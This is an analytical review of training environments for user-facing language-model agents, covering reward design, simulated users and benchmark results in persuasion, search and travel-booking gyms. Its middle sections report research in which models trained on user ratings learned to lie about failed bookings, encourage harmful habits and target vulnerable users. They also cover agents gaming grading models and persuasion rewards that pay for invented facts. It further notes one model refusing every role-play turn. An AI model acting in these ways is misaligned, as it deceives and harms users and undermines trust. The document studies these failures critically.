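These games may teach agents something about serving users, mainly because they reward patience. In TelepathyGym, an agent that asks ten good questions and then guesses correctly receives zero reward for each question and is rewarded only for the guess. An agent choosing a flight for a traveler needs the same patience to ask about layovers first. Abdulhai and colleagues said that language models rarely ask clarifying questions or explicitly gather information, which they considered a general weakness.

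The main reason for doubt is that the user in these games has no preferences to satisfy and loses no time or money when the agent guesses wrong. The agent also knows from the start that something is hidden and that its job is to find it. With a real request, much of the difficulty is noticing that a detail is missing and deciding whether it is worth asking about.

Researchers who use the gyms often describe them by the kind of reasoning they require. Wang and Jiang say TurtleGym requires lateral thinking, TelepathyGym logical reasoning and FunctionGym mathematical reasoning. Kong and colleagues regard FunctionGym as a test of inferring rules rather than a dialogue with a user.

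The UserRL experiments held TelepathyGym out of training, so its results give some evidence, though weak, of what carries over from other gyms. Qwen3-4B identified 20 of the 41 entities before training and between 19 and 26 after it, depending on the training variant. With so few tasks, even the largest gain, six entities, could easily be chance.

The later results are more convincing. Phan and colleagues tested four trained versions of Qwen3-8B with nine simulated users each, and the trained agent beat the untrained one in all 36 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent because they use the same 41 entities, but such a consistent gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

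Training therefore transfers to TelepathyGym, but the gain need not come from attention to users. The training gyms include TurtleGym, which uses the same yes/no question format, so the model has already been trained on that format even though the game is new.

IntentionGym, also held out, is a better place to look for attention to needs because its users want help with a vague request. Two of the agents from the MIMESIS study differ only in which model played the user during training:

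| Qwen3-8B agent | TelepathyGym | IntentionGym |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.390 | 1.746 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 as the user | 0.569 | 1.649 |
| Trained with MIMESIS as the user | 0.575 | 1.929 |

Both agents became much better at guessing entities, by almost the same amount, but one became worse at clarifying requests while the other improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, was the best guesser in the UserRL tests but scored only 1.590 at clarifying requests in IntentionGym, below the untrained Qwen3-4B's 1.740. GPT-4o, also closed, did well at both.

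These results suggest that skill at the games is a poor guide to how well an agent will clarify a real request. They don't show that training on the games is useless, because every agent also trained on travel booking, customer service and persuasion. To find out, researchers could train one agent only on the games and another only on travel and customer service, then compare the two in IntentionGym.

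## Persuasion and other environments that reward a change in the user

In PersuadeGym, the user states a firm opinion at the start, and the agent earns a reward by talking them out of it. The user has no hidden need for the agent to find out. Other researchers have built environments that reward the agent for the user's approval. In both cases, the agent can raise its score by influencing the user instead of solving their problem.

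### How PersuadeGym works

The opinions come from the dataset behind Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, a 2024 study of how much a written argument changes people's views. It covers 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Each topic has a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56. People and several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words in favor of the claims.

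PersuadeGym gives a simulated user one claim and an argument for it, and the agent has to argue against the claim. The gym has 420 tasks, so it probably uses most claims several times with different arguments. Unless Qian and colleagues used separate claims for training and testing, a trained agent has already practiced on many of the test claims.

The user's stance has seven levels: Strongly Agree, Agree, Partly Agree, Neutral, Partly Disagree, Disagree and Strongly Disagree. Every user starts at Strongly Agree. After each argument, the agent earns the number of levels the user has moved toward disagreement, divided by six. If the claim is that anti-aging therapies should be available even if they are expensive, a conversation could go like this:

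| Turn | Agent's argument | Stance afterward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The money would save more lives in basic health care | Agree | 1/6 |
| 2 | Only the rich could afford the therapies | Neutral | 2/6 |
| 3 | Aging is a natural process | Neutral | 0 |
| 4 | Longer lives would strain pension systems | Partly Disagree | 1/6 |

The total is 4/6, or 0.67. The agent loses no reward if the user moves back toward agreement, so it may be rewarded twice for the same level if the user wavers.

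The formula Qian and colleagues give for this scaling is linear, so three one-level steps earn as much as one three-level jump. However, they call the scaling exponential and say that it encourages large shifts over small ones.

The same model call plays the user and judges the result. The prompt instructs the model to respond naturally and point out logical fallacies, and allows it to change its mind if the evidence is compelling. The model returns its private reasoning, a reply to the agent and its new stance. The model's own report is the only evidence that an argument worked, and it might report a new stance because the argument was good or because it tends to agree with whoever is talking.

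*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses an environment called PersuArena, in which the simulated user first replies to the agent and a second pass then probes what the user believes. The reward is the change in that belief. Measuring belief separately from the reply should help when a user is polite but unconvinced. However, the simulated user is a language model, so the method can't show whether a person would have changed their mind.

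### Scores before and after training

The table shows average scores on PersuadeGym's 42 test tasks, where 1 means every user ended at Strongly Disagree. As in the other gyms, Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the user, while Kong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Results from | Untrained | After UserRL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qian and colleagues | 0.405 | 0.452–0.579 |
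| Qwen3-8B | Qian and colleagues | – | 0.504–0.540 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qian and colleagues | 0.532 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qian and colleagues | 0.532 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qian and colleagues | 0.425 | – |
| GPT-4o | Qian and colleagues | 0.377 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Kong and colleagues | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kong and colleagues | 0.289 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Kong and colleagues | 0.683 | – |
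| Gemini 3 Flash | Kong and colleagues | 0.695 | – |

Training produced modest gains in every model that was scored both before and after. The best of the trained Qwen3-4B models moved its users by 3.5 levels on average, up from 2.4 before training. The untrained Qwen3-14B moved them by 3.2, about as much as the trained 8B models. InfoPO, which gives extra credit for informative turns, did somewhat better than UserRL training, with scores of 0.556 for Qwen3-4B and 0.535 for Qwen2.5-7B.

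Among the closed models, GPT-4o-mini beat both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite doing badly in most of the other gyms. GPT-4o had the lowest score of all, even though the model it had to persuade was also GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini may be more persuasive, but the score could also reflect which arguments happen to work on GPT-4o.

### The same agent with different users

The nine-user tests by Phan and colleagues provide a way to check, because only the model playing the user changes down each column of this table. The Qwen3-8B agent, the tasks and the scoring stay the same. The last agent also learned from coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts and replies.

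| Model playing the user | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 as the user | Trained with MIMESIS as the user | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.575 | 0.452 | 0.619 | 0.687 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.548 | 0.385 | 0.429 | 0.282 |
| Ditto-8B | 0.504 | 0.425 | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Osim-8B | 0.496 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.524 |
| Sotopia-7B | 0.488 | 0.464 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| HumanLM-8B | 0.460 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.659 |
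| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.266 | 0.139 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.095 |

The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 0.452 when GPT-5.6 played the user and 0.087 when Kimi K3 did. These scores mean that it moved GPT-5.6 by 2.7 levels on average and Kimi K3 by half a level. Its TravelGym scores varied much less, from 0.099 to 0.153.

The ranking of the agents, as well as their scores, depends on which model plays the user. The coached agent is the best of the four with GPT-5.6 as the user and the worst with Claude Sonnet 5, where the untrained agent comes first. The user models therefore differ in more than stubbornness. Even if every agent is tested on the same user model, a PersuadeGym score describes how that model responds to the agent, rather than how persuasive the agent is in general.

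Training with GPT-5.5 also made the agent worse with all eight of these users, even though the training included PersuadeGym. The agent may have learned arguments that work mainly on GPT-5.5, or practice in the other gyms may have weakened its arguments. The published scores aren't enough to determine which.

The ninth user model, Claude Opus 5, is missing from the table because it refused to play the role. It returned an empty response on all 672 turns that Phan and colleagues examined. Each time, the environment responded with a stock sentence about not understanding the argument, left the user's stance unchanged and gave no reward. Every agent therefore scored zero, and someone who saw only the scores might conclude that Claude Opus 5 was impossible to persuade.

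In 2024, Anthropic tried using models in place of human participants in a persuasion study, but the models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic suggested that models may favor their own arguments, agree too readily, or lack the judgment the task requires. Most of the human participants moved by zero or one point on a seven-point scale, while GPT-5.6 moved by 4.1 levels on average when it talked with the coached agent. The comparison is loose, since the participants read only one argument and did not all start at the top of the scale, but it suggests that some simulated users are much too easy to convince.

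### Changing a mind whether or not the claim is true

PersuadeGym measures success only by the user's reaction, while most of the other gyms have a separate standard, such as whether the hotel has parking, the reservation is correct, or the guess matches the entity. Its dataset contains claims on both sides of each topic, so an agent with a perfect score on both sides would have talked one user out of a view and another user out of the opposite view.

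The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent's arguments are true. An invented statistic gets the same reward as a real one if the simulated user accepts it, and the simulated user can't look anything up. Fabrication can persuade people too. Of the four prompts Anthropic tried for writing arguments, the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources was the most persuasive overall.

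*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied this on a much larger scale, with more than 91,000 conversations and 466,769 fact-checkable claims. Some of the models had received extra training to make them more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* takes a more hopeful view of the same research. The amount of information a model provided predicted how persuasive it was, whatever strategy the prompt asked for. Stafford concludes that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no special power over their audience. This is a good reason to doubt that models are irresistibly persuasive. It is less reassuring about training, because a reward for persuasion encourages an agent to provide more information whether or not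 that information is accurate.

### When the user's approval is the reward

An agent doesn't need an assignment to persuade anyone in order to learn manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four kinds of conversation:

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
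|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

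The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. In each round, the model talked with simulated users for one or two turns, and a language model rated its messages as the user would. The researchers then trained the model to favor its behavior in the highest-rated conversations and avoid its behavior in the lowest-rated ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

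TravelGym also makes some searches fail by design, but fixed rules check the agent's final choice, so the agent gains nothing by lying about a failure. In booking-assistance, the reward is the user's rating and the user dislikes hearing about errors, so the agent earns a higher reward by lying about a failure than by reporting it.

### Targeting a small minority

Because most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users rated harmful encouragement highly. Those users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

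Some made-up numbers show why the reward favors this. Suppose independent users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. With 2 percent vulnerable users, the average ratings are:

- **Good advice for everyone:** 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.796
- **Harmful encouragement for everyone:** 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- **Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only:** 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

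Targeting gets the highest average rating, but only by 0.006, which a developer watching that average would hardly notice. Standard tests did not reveal the targeting either. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

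They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably everywhere. In the booking-assistance environment, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to detect, and probably for a user too.

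All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them vulnerable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, especially in action-advice, where the user has a good experience after choosing the harmful option. The experiments therefore can't measure how common such behavior would be in a real product. But the targeting result does not require most users to be vulnerable, and it seems very likely that at least a few real users would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

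The effect of longer conversations is also unclear. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Reasons to build such environments

Persuasion is often legitimate. A doctor may try to persuade a patient to exercise, and the change is supposed to benefit the patient. An agent that negotiates a lower price has to change the seller's mind, but it does so on behalf of its user, and the seller knows that the two sides want different things. PersuadeGym fits neither case, because the simulated user has not asked for help and gains nothing by changing their mind.

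An assistant also has to be able to disagree. The models in political-questions learned to endorse whatever the user believed, while PersuadeGym rewards an agent for arguing against the user's view. Such practice could help counter flattery if the agent learns to disagree when the user is wrong, and not just whenever disagreement is rewarded.

Environments like these can also help measure the risk of political persuasion by models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses in total. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. Developers need to know how persuasive a model is before they release it. A simulated user would make the test cheap enough to repeat for every new version, but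 PersuadeGym's results suggest that simulated users are not yet reliable enough to replace people.

### Should agents train in them?

UserRL both tests a model's persuasiveness and trains it to be more persuasive, although the testing does not require the training. It also trains the same model to book travel and serve customers. An agent that has learned to wear down a user's resistance could use that skill to sell them a hotel they don't want. No one has shown that UserRL agents do this, but it would not show up in their published scores. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one environment often carried over to others. Phan and colleagues cite that work in discussing risks, and say that their scores do not measure effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

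A better reward could remove some of the problem. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains an agent to ask for charitable donations and deducts reward if the user agrees and then has second thoughts. The penalty reduced these reversals and slightly increased donations. It discourages pressure that works only briefly, but the agent would still earn full reward for a donation won through a lasting false belief. The system also estimates the user's personality at every turn and adapts to it. This may make its appeals more relevant, but an agent would need the same information to find vulnerable users.

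The reasons against training a general-purpose assistant on PersuadeGym's current reward seem stronger than the reasons for it. The reward does not depend on whether the assistant's arguments are true, and the possible benefit is a modest gain in a score that depends heavily on who plays the user.

An easy way to improve PersuadeGym would be to adapt a control from Anthropic's study. The study showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely changed. PersuadeGym could include facts like these and deduct reward whenever an agent talks the user out of one. The same tasks would test the simulated user, because a model that abandons such facts after a few clever messages should not be used to judge arguments.

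## Searching to answer a user's question

In UserRL's SearchGym, the user asks a complete factual question, and the agent searches the web for the answer but cannot ask the user anything. Qian and colleagues describe it as a test of general helpfulness and reasoning. The gym is not used in training, so it shows whether agents trained to interact with users can still answer an ordinary question.

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated web for training search agents and is unrelated to the UserRL environment of the same name.

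### Two-step questions on the live web

The gym's 125 questions come from Bamboogle, a benchmark that Ofir Press and colleagues published in 2022. Each question takes two facts to answer. According to *OptiSet* (2026), the evidence is on Wikipedia, but typing the whole question into a search engine often doesn't produce the right answer. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the questions as adversarially constructed to require several searches.

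One question asks who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded. An episode could go like this, with the search results shortened:

```
search   Citibank founding year    -> 1812             reward 0
search   US president in 1812      -> James Madison    reward 0
answer   James Madison             -> correct          reward 1
```

Each search goes to the live web through Serper, a commercial service, and returns titles and short excerpts. The agent may search at most five times. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

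A wrong answer doesn't end the episode. Under the 16-turn limit of the UserRL experiments, an agent that uses all five searches can still submit 11 answers. The score can therefore be higher than the share of questions the agent gets right on its first try.

The agent doesn't have to search. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 47 percent of the Bamboogle questions from memory, but only 32 percent when they gave it five Wikipedia documents retrieved using the question itself as the query. Searching once with the whole question can be worse than not searching, so an agent has to split the question into steps.

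### Little room left at the top

SearchGym is the easiest of the eight gyms for strong models. "Training" in this table again means training on other gyms.

| Agent | Results from | Untrained | After UserRL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qian and colleagues | 0.856 | 0.840–0.864 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qian and colleagues | – | 0.832–0.888 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qian and colleagues | 0.512 | – |
| GPT-4o | Qian and colleagues | 0.880 | – |
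| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Qian and colleagues | 0.928 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Kong and colleagues | 0.444 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4.1 | Kong and colleagues | 0.480 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kong and colleagues | 0.968 | – |

In 2025, both Gemini 2.5 models answered 116 of the 125 questions. In 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered 121, so a better model could answer at most four more.

The lower scores are harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues found that training changed Qwen3-4B's score by at most two questions in either direction. Kong and colleagues gave the same untrained model about half the score that Qian and colleagues did. Their method, InfoPO, raised it to 0.849, roughly the untrained model's score in Qian and colleagues' results. As in TauGym, much of that gain probably came from learning to use the tool. Tool use may also explain why GPT-4.1 scored far below the older GPT-4o.

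Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself. One question is when the most populous national capital was established, and the stored answer is 1045 BC, the date for Beijing. An agent that counts whole metropolitan areas could reasonably choose Tokyo instead. Asking the user which count they mean would help, but the gym doesn't allow that.

Another question is who produced the longest-running video game franchise. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that a search system answered Nintendo, for Super Mario, because that was the answer in its documents. The expected answer is MECC, for *The Oregon Trail*. Stored answers to questions like this can also go out of date when records are broken.

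### Questions that search can't settle

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, made search harder by leaving out information that only the user can supply. Their benchmark has 210 questions, 139 in English and 71 in Chinese. To write one, an annotator follows four steps:

1. Choose a little-known target and a popular alternative that resembles it, such as the Swiss sport Hornussen and baseball.
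2. List what the two have in common and what is true only of the target.
3. Write a question that uses only the common features. In this case, it describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it.
4. Put the target's distinctive features in a hidden context. Hornussen players hit a plastic puck with a long rod, on a fan-shaped field about 300 meters long.

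The agent sees only the question. In each round, it can search the web, ask the simulated user a yes/no question, or give its final answer. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, sees the hidden context and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". If the agent asks whether the players hit a ball, the reply should be "no", which rules out baseball.

Other annotators checked that the full description fits only one answer and that the first five pages of Google results don't answer the question. Deng and colleagues also tried each question on three models that couldn't ask the user anything, and revised it if at least two answered correctly.

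The main test allowed ten rounds. The table compares it with versions that removed one of the agent's options or gave the agent the hidden context from the start.

| Model | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Given the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
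| o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models in the main test, at 13.7 percent. Scores for search alone are low partly because the group rewrote questions that models could answer without asking. More surprisingly, seven of the eight models tested in every version scored higher when they could only ask questions than when they could also search, and the eighth scored the same. The models apparently used rounds to search when they should have asked questions.

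The prompt can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 asked the user something in only 11 percent of its rounds, because the prompt included a warning that most questions have hidden complexities and that the agent's first understanding was probably incomplete.

The yes/no format accounts for some of the difficulty. When the simulated user could answer in ordinary sentences, GPT-5's score rose to 25.7 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed.

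### Making models ask

Deng and colleagues also required agents to ask a minimum number of questions, from two to ten, before answering. They used a subset of 50 test questions, so each is worth two percentage points. The table shows each model's best result under this rule and its result with up to 20 rounds and no required minimum.

| Model | Questions asked by choice | Score | Questions asked when forced | Best score |
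|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20% | 9.4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 10% | 12.6 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 10.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 8% | 11.2 | 6% |

Choosing the best of five settings exaggerates the gains a little, but GPT-5 clearly benefited. Deng and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident and don't use their ability to ask questions. That fits GPT-5, which asked few or no questions before answering in 70.5 percent of its failures, but not GPT-4o-mini, which asked many questions and gained little from them.

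An agent also has to ask about the right thing. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked the user four questions and searched three times, but kept to features of hockey and answered "Ice Hockey". Even when forced to ask questions, GPT-5 scored far below the 68 percent it reached with the full context.

The benchmark is biased because the right answer is always the obscure alternative, whereas most real users who describe a sport like this probably mean baseball. Like IntentionGym, it also has no tasks where asking is unnecessary. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

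### When the answer key and the documents disagree

Unlike InteractComp, which changes what the user says, Zhang and colleagues change what the agent searches. They focus on training, which needs far more searches than testing. With 30,000 questions, eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, one pass through the data takes 720,000 searches. They estimate that a training run costs over $500.

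A free alternative is to search a stored copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1, an earlier system, did this with a copy from 2018 and questions from two existing collections. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check those questions, and it found problems with 20.6 percent of them:

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 12.8% | India's rank among the world's economies, stored as seventh |
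| The question is unclear | 4.7% | "when does 13 reasons why season 2 episode 1?" |
| The stored answer is wrong | 2.8% | The monkey in *The Lion King*, stored as Kwaheri instead of Rafiki |
| The question mixes languages | 0.4% | A question in Spanish with an answer stored in English |

Errors like these can train an agent to give wrong answers. GRPO, the training method Zhang and colleagues use, makes several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven of eight attempts correctly answer "Rafiki" and score 0, while one answers "Kwaheri" and scores 1. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely. UserRL never trains on SearchGym, so a bad stored answer there lowers an agent's score but doesn't change its behavior.

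The 20.6 percent figure probably overstates the damage, because most of the flagged answers are out of date and the 2018 documents the agent searched may well support them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the agent can't tell which year the question is about.

They also blame the flawed questions for the collapse of Search-R1's training after about 160 steps. That evidence is weaker, because they compared two systems that differ in more than their data. The training algorithm also matters. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 52.6 percent on seven benchmarks when trained with PPO, but 39.7 percent with GRPO.

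### A made-up world to search

To make the answers and documents agree, Zhang and colleagues generated both from the same facts:

1. A program creates a network of fictional people, cities, companies and other entities, with connections such as "was born in".
2. A language model writes an encyclopedia page for each of about 3,600 entities.
3. The program tests each connection with 15 search queries and keeps it only if at least five of them find the right page.
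4. A language model turns chains of these connections into more than 41,000 questions. A simple one might ask for the official language of the country where a certain person's home city lies.

Generating all this cost about $50, and searching it is free. The agent can search for excerpts or open a full page. It can't answer from memory, because none of the entities exist.

That makes the questions much harder than Bamboogle's for models that rely on memorized knowledge. On the more complex ones, Qwen3-8B scored 3.3 percent before training and 40.6 percent after, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.6 percent.

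Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the skill carries over to real information. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained in the simulation with two versions of ASearcher, a search agent built on a model of the same size. GAIA and xbench are sets of difficult research tasks on the live web, and a model passes a task if any of its four attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Trained in the simulation | ASearcher, trained on the live web | ASearcher, trained on stored documents |
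|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question sets, average | 58.6% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Bamboogle (one of the seven) | 64.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| GAIA | 42.7% | 38.8% | 26.2% |
| xbench | 49.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

The simulation-trained model averaged 55.7 percent across all nine benchmarks, against 50.4 percent for the web-trained one, a relative gain of 10.6 percent. About a third of that gain comes from xbench. The lead on GAIA is four of 103 tasks. The ASearcher trained on stored documents did slightly better overall than the web-trained version, so the simulation-trained model's relative gain over it is smaller, at about 8 percent.

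Some of the gain may come from outside the simulation. After the main training, Zhang and colleagues trained the model for another 200 steps on real questions with stored Wikipedia pages to get it used to real documents. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of this step. The starting model also matters, since the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 46.5 percent on the seven question sets after the same kind of training.

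Still, these results are a good reason to use simulated search early in training, when cheap searches and reliable rewards matter most. It is less suitable as the only preparation for the real web. The instructions for writing the pages forbid contradictions, so the agent gets little practice deciding which of two conflicting sources to trust. TravelGym's fixed lists of options don't provide that practice either.

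## What the turn rewards pay for and how they add up

TravelGym gives a reward of 0.2 for a valid search, while SearchGym gives none. Some gyms reward an agent for finding something out, some for improving on its earlier performance, and some only for the result. Each rule leaves the agent a different way to earn reward without helping the user.

| Rewards go to | Gym | What earns a reward | How an agent could earn it without helping |
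|---|---|---|---|
| Finding something out | TravelGym | 0.2 per preference or valid search, and up to 1.0 per booking | Ask and search, but never book |
| Finding something out | IntentionGym | 0.4 to 1.0 per missing detail | Ask good questions and ignore the replies |
| Improvement | TurtleGym | The gain over the best explanation so far | Mislead the model that grades explanations |
| Improvement | PersuadeGym | 1/6 per level of movement toward disagreement | Win back the same ground twice, or make false claims |
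| The result | FunctionGym | 1 for the right number | Submit one guess after another |
| The result | TelepathyGym | 1 for the right entity | Submit one guess after another |
| The result | SearchGym | 1 for the right answer | Submit one guess after another |
| The result | TauGym | Tau-Bench's reward for a completed task | Pass a weak check, sometimes by doing nothing |

### Questions and searches in TravelGym

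A Travel-444 trip has three bookings with four preferences each. If the environment gives a reward of 0.2 once for each of the 12 preferences and each of the three searches, these rewards add up to (12 + 3) × 0.2 = 3.0, as much as the reward for three perfect bookings. The conversations below all fit within the 16 turns of the UserRL experiments.

| Conversation | Turns | Sum of turn rewards | Final score |
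|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches, 12 preferences, no bookings | 15 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Three searches, no questions, three correct bookings that miss the cheapest option | 6 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Three searches, ten preferences, three perfect bookings | 16 | 5.6 | 1.00 |

The third conversation earns the highest total reward, so an agent that maximized its reward would still book the whole trip. But early in training, a model rarely produces a conversation like the third, and a training method that compares only totals can't distinguish the first from the second.

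The rewards also do little to discourage guessing. An agent that ignores the noise options and guesses among the other 13 earns 0.2 on average, the same as a successful question earns. But only 28 percent of GPT-4o's messages to the user drew out a preference, so its average message earned less than 0.06. Asking is worth more than that only if the agent uses the reply to make a better booking.

These sums assume that an agent can't collect the same reward twice. That is true of preferences, because an agent earns nothing for asking about one the user has already revealed. Qian and colleagues don't specify what happens when an agent repeats a search or submits several correct options for one booking. If repeated searches earned 0.2 each, an agent could earn 2.6 by searching for the same flights 16 times, even though every fifth search fails. If an agent were rewarded for every correct option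 it submitted, it could also earn 2.6 from a single list of flights, although the traveler can take only one.

In the UserRL experiments, the small rewards for questions and searches did not displace booking. Training more than tripled Qwen3-4B's final score, which excludes those rewards.

*OpenReward* (2025) tests a rule that would close the loophole. It trains a model to judge long answers using tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the judgment was rewarded. A similar rule in TravelGym could reward questions about flights only if the agent then booked a suitable flight, so the first conversation in the table would receive no reward. An untrained model seldom books correctly, however, so it would rarely receive the small rewards when they would help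 it most.

### Rewards for improvement

TurtleGym's rule is harder to exploit because the rewards add up to the score of the best explanation. An agent whose four explanations score 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 receives 0.9 in total. If the environment instead rewarded each improvement over the previous explanation and ignored declines, the agent would receive 1.0. It could then raise its total by submitting a bad explanation before every good one.

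PersuadeGym appears to have this flaw, since it deducts nothing when the user moves back toward agreement. Suppose a user moves three levels toward disagreement, slips back two and then regains those two. If the environment measures each change from the previous turn, the agent earns 3/6 + 0 + 2/6 = 5/6 for a net change of 3/6. If the user wavered often enough, the total could exceed 1, the value meant to represent complete persuasion.

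Recording the best stance so far, as TurtleGym does with explanations, would prevent rewarding the same gain twice. But it would still reward an agent in full for a user who changed their mind and later changed it back. Deducting 1/6 for every level lost would be better, because the total would always match the user's final stance.

The way TurtleGym adds up rewards doesn't prevent errors by the model that grades answers. Yao and colleagues found that agents in training learned to submit long answers that caused the grading model to mistakenly award points or reveal parts of the story.

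### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding small rewards to guide an agent toward a larger one is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when it is safe. In one of their examples of unsafe shaping, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A PersuadeGym agent that let the user slip back and then persuaded them again would be doing much the same thing.

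Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it reaches a more promising state and loses when it falls back. Over three moves, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

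Every potential in between cancels out, however long the episode. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ₀ remains, and that was fixed before the agent did anything. Shaping therefore changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy without it is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best.

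TurtleGym matches the formula exactly when the discount factor γ is 1. If the ordinary reward is the best score, given at the end, and the potential is the best score so far, then the shaped reward on each turn is the improvement in the best score, which is what TurtleGym gives. The two differ when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.8, for example, an agent whose best score is 0.5 should lose 0.1 for a turn without progress (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1), but TurtleGym deducts nothing.

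TravelGym comes close. Its potential would be 0.2 for every preference the agent has drawn out and every successful search, and the environment rewards the agent as the potential rises. But it never returns the potential to zero. To do so with γ = 1, it would have to subtract all the small rewards at the end of the conversation. The three conversations in the earlier table would then total 0, 2.4 and 3.0, exactly three times their final scores.

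With this correction, the small rewards cancel out completely if a training method uses only the total reward for a conversation, so they no longer encourage good questions. They help only if the method also gives credit to individual turns.

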